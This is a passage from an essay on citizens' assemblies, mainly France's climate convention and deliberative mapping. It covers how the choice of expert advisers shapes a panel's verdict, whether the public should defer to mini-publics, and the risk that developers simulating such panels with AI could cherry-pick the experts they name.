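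The citizens had also proposed a levy of at least €30 on short flights and €60 on long ones, when the existing charge was between €1.50 and €18. Danièle Obono, an opposition member of the Assemblée nationale, complained in the debate that the bill instead set a future aim for carbon pricing and that it called for a report.

The convention met for an eighth session in February 2021, before parliament debated the bill, to grade the government's response from 0 to 10. Members gave an average of 3.3 for the follow-up overall and 2.5 for whether it would allow France to reach its emissions target fairly. About 20 of the 96 members who voted on the first question gave a zero. The researchers suspect these were protest votes, since a similar number gave zeros on many individual measures however closely the government had followed them. Without those votes, the average would have been about 4.2.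 When asked how much citizens' assemblies could improve French democracy, the same members gave an average of 7.6.

The government estimated that its bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target, and France's High Council on Climate suggested that the true effect would be smaller. Parliament agreed on the law in July. The one referendum Macron had accepted, on changing the first article of the constitution, never took place.

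### Appraising the same options separately

In France, experts and citizens worked on the same texts, so it is hard to tell whose judgement a proposal reflects. In 2007, Jacquelin Burgess and colleagues in Britain described deliberative mapping, a design that keeps the two groups apart. They tested it on the "kidney gap", the shortage of donor organs for people with kidney failure.

Specialists and four groups of citizens appraised a range of options by the same method. They chose criteria, such as safety, and scored each option on each criterion under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. They also weighted the criteria by importance. The specialists did this in individual interviews and the citizens in panels, and the citizens met the specialists to ask questions. These citizens did the whole appraisal themselves, whereas NICE's Citizens Council discussed values and left the appraisal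 of drugs to experts.

The method makes it possible to see why two groups disagree. Suppose there are two options and two criteria, the number of patients helped and safety. All the figures here are invented. Specialists give the criteria weights of 70 and 30 per cent, and citizens give them 40 and 60. On the two criteria, specialists score option A at 80 and 40 and option B at 50 and 90. Citizens score A at 80 and 30 and B at 45 and 90. Combining each group's weights with each group's scores gives these weighted totals:

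| Weights | Scores | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Specialists' | Specialists' | 68 | 62 |
| Specialists' | Citizens' | 65 | 58.5 |
| Citizens' | Specialists' | 56 | 74 |
| Citizens' | Citizens' | 50 | 72 |

Option A wins with the specialists' weights and option B wins with the citizens' weights, whichever scores are used. The groups therefore disagree about what matters, and more technical information would not resolve that disagreement. If the winner had depended on the scores rather than the weights, the groups would have disagreed about what the options would do, and specialists could try to settle that with evidence.

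This separation has limits. The groups may choose different criteria, which makes their scores hard to combine. Citizens also still learn about the options from particular specialists. Researchers can partly measure these specialists' influence by asking citizens to score the options before and after meeting them. The method also needs an existing list of options, whereas the French citizens had to come up with their own.

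### Naming the experts in the question

A description of the members isn't enough for a model to predict what a convention like the French one would decide, because the result depends on the briefing, as it did with the British juries on explainable AI. In co-construction, the experts also help write the options, so the model would have to predict the text that members and advisers would write together as well as how the members would vote on it.

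The choice of advisers could change a panel's verdict. Suppose a panel is considering a proposed safety rule that six of ten qualified engineers support and four oppose. The organisers draw three of the ten by lot as advisers, and the panel always follows the majority of the three. Of the 120 possible teams, 80 include at least two supporters, so the same citizens would reject the rule one time in three even though the draw was fair. An organiser who picked the three by hand could get either verdict. Real citizens defer less to their advisers, as the row over the carbon tax shows, so the effect would usually be smaller.

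If a developer asks a model for a predicted verdict without naming the experts, the model has to fill in some, and nobody can check which. Naming them gives the developer influence over the answer. In France, the prime minister appointed two people to lead the governance committee, those two appointed 13 more, and the committee appointed 25 advisers. Journalists and participants could question these people. A company using a simulation could change the advisers by editing a line of text, try 20 different teams and publish the verdict it liked best.

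An independent body could reduce this risk by publishing a rule for choosing experts before anyone runs the model. The rule might let critics of the company nominate half of the experts, or draw them by lot from a list of qualified people. The developer would then predict the verdict for 100 teams chosen under the rule and report all the results. The choice of experts hardly matters if 95 teams lead to the same verdict, but if only 60 do, the company can't honestly claim to know what citizens would decide. Someone still has to write the rule and decide who is qualified, but outsiders can examine one rule more easily than thousands of choices.

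To check a model's predictions about the effect of the advisers, organisers would need several validation panels with different experts. They could limit the cost by testing only the few questions where the model predicts the choice of experts will matter most.

Deliberative mapping takes fewer resources when the options are already known. A developer could predict the weights that citizens would give to each criterion and take the scores from specialists. Replacing one specialist with another would change only the scores, and anyone could recalculate the result. This works only to the extent that the citizens' weights don't depend on which experts they have heard.

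### Why should everyone else accept the result?

Even if a convention's proposals are good and its advisers were fair, the rest of the public has to decide whether to accept the proposals. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people who did not take part have no good reason to defer to those who did.

Supporters of mini-publics often reply that the members are ordinary people. Lafont partly agrees, since people chosen by lot are unlikely to have the hidden agendas of politicians or lobbyists. But people disagree about values, and a representative panel includes those disagreements. Someone outside the panel can't assume they would have sided with its majority, because the minority heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. They can read the panel's reasons and see whether they agree, but then they are relying on their own judgement rather than the panel's.

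She thinks deliberation makes the problem worse, because the more members learn, the less their opinions resemble those of the public they are supposed to represent. She cites the political scientist John Parkinson, who observes that members come to resemble experts on the issue more than they resemble ordinary citizens. If people should follow a panel because it makes better decisions, it is hard to explain why actual experts shouldn't decide instead.

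Defenders answer that nobody can study every public question, so everyone has to rely on others for some of them. Giraudet and colleagues summarise research suggesting that voters can use a mini-public's conclusion as a cue, much as they might use a recommendation from a group they trust. Landemore, who co-wrote the French study, is among those who have suggested another answer, which is to hold a referendum afterwards so that the public makes the final decision. Ireland held three referendums after citizens' assemblies, and voters followed the assembly's recommendation in two of them.

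This is a good reply to the charge that mini-publics take decisions away from the public, but it works only if the public gets a say. The French citizens could have asked for referendums on their technical proposals, but 60 to 80 per cent of the votes were against it. Some members feared that people would vote for or against Macron, and others did not want to campaign. But a common argument was that the public would not be as "enlightened" as they had become, which is very close to what Lafont warns about.

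Expert help strengthens her objection when the case for a measure rests on knowledge that only the advisers have. The convention's report ran to 460 pages with many legal appendices, and few voters would have read it. Many members said publicly that a climate scientist's opening presentation had radically changed their attitude, but most of the public had not shared that experience. If the members mostly trusted their advisers, outsiders who defer to the members are deferring to advisers they did not choose.

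Expert help can also weaken the objection. A lawyer who turns "fewer short flights" into a ban with a stated time limit gives the public something definite to accept or reject. In surveys of about 1,000 people in spring 2020 and another 1,000 that autumn, more than 65 per cent supported each of the measures proposed for a referendum. Most had never heard of the convention, so they were judging the measures without deferring to anyone. Support might have fallen during a referendum campaign, especially as 74 per cent of those in the autumn survey who knew about the convention doubted that its members were representative.

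People have even less reason to defer to a predicted verdict, because no citizens have considered the question. Publishing the simulated discussion, as Leike suggests, would at most give readers arguments to judge for themselves.
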